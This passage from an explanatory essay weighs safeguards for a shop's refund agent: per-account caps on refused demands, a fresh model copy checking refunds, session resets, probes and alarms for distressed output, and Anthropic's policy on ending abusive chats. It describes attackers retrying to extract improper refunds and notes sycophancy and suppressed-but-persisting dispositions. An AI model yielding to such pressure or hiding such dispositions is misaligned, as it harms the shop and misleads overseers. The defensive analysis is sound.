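Suppose that each demand has a 2% chance of getting an improper refund out of the agent. The chance that at least one demand succeeds would be 33% over twenty demands and 10% over five. A limit of five per session does little good if the customer can open four sessions, so the shop counts refused demands by account and passes the case to a person after the fifth. The refund tool rejects refunds on orders older than 30 days unless a member of staff approves them. Before refunding any order that the agent could refund, the tool asks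 a fresh copy of the model for a decision, giving it the order record and the shop's rules but not the conversation, and a person decides if the two answers differ.

The shop resets the session if the conversation has grown too long, so it doesn't have to judge whether the agent is under strain. The new session gets the order record, the rules, the number of refused demands and a plain note of any real complaint, such as a left earpiece that has stopped working. That complaint might entitle the customer to a warranty repair, and an agent could easily overlook it after twelve messages about refunds.

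### Ending abusive conversations

The shop could also let its agent end conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this option for rare, extreme cases in which attempts to redirect the user had failed. The user could start a new chat immediately.

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that its *Usage Policy* would prohibit users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", effective 12 November. In CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company says the rule applies only to extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing. EconoTimes reports that ending the conversation is still the main response to abuse, both on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

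Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for bullying Claude. Its general terms allow Anthropic to warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of breaking its rules, so a ban is possible.

The reliability case for all this is weak. Experiments on rude prompts have found effects in opposite directions. EconoTimes cites one by Yin and co-authors, in which impolite wording often lowered performance, and one by Dobariya and Kumar, in which ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite. Ending the conversation also leaves the customer's legitimate problem unsolved, and it is a weak security measure because an attacker can open a new chat. A separate part of the policy addresses the security risk directly by prohibiting jailbreaking without permission, whether the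 user is polite or abusive.

Anthropic's case for ending a few extreme conversations depends on the possibility that its models have moral status, which it considers uncertain, and not on reliability. Someone who gives that possibility some weight may find the drawbacks of ending those conversations acceptable.

### The policies compared

| Policy | Main cost | Evidence | On reliability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
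| Alarm on distressed text | False alarms; silent on most new models | Did not predict misbehaviour in Gemma | Record it, but don't act on it automatically |
| Internal probe | Access to activations; recalibration for each model | Weak prediction in one model | Worth researching |
| Known-answer questions, pooled | Extra calls; writing realistic questions | Simulations and a few recorded tests | Yes, with many sessions |
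| Re-asking in a fresh context | A second call | Follows from the definition; little direct testing | Yes, before costly actions |
| Turn limit | Cuts off long tasks | No published error rates behind Bing's cap | Only where tasks are short |
| Limit on failed attempts | Stops some tasks that would have succeeded | More tries give attackers more success | Yes, counted by account |
| Reset when uncertainty jumps | Two extra passes; lost details | Gains with older models and cooperative users | As a trial |
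| Verified record | Building and maintaining it | Large gains in three models | Yes, where the facts fit a record |
| Change of model | New weaknesses; another hand-off | No direct test of switching under pressure | For disputed questions, with a clean context |
| Ending abusive conversations | Leaves legitimate tasks undone | Small, inconsistent effects of rudeness | No |

Several of these verdicts would change if we assumed that the model's welfare matters. That assumption could justify ending conversations, resetting a distressed model whose work is still sound, or running probes that barely predict errors. These policies would not prevent mistakes any better, and an operator who adopts them for the model's sake should still count the unfinished tasks as a drawback.

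Training a model to be calmer has some support on both grounds, though the two versions of Gemma that improved most also became worse at correcting errors. Jhaveri and colleagues argue against making models as "happy" as possible, because very positive states carry risks such as sycophancy. They also warn that training these states away altogether might suppress their expression but leave the underlying dispositions in place.

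The reliability and welfare grounds conflict on testing. Reliability is a reason to test how a model behaves after long runs of failure and rejection before releasing it. If models have welfare, those tests may harm the model, and a developer would want to run only as many as the results require. Anthropic's rule against needless cruelty doesn't cover model testing, so it doesn't determine how many tests are needed.
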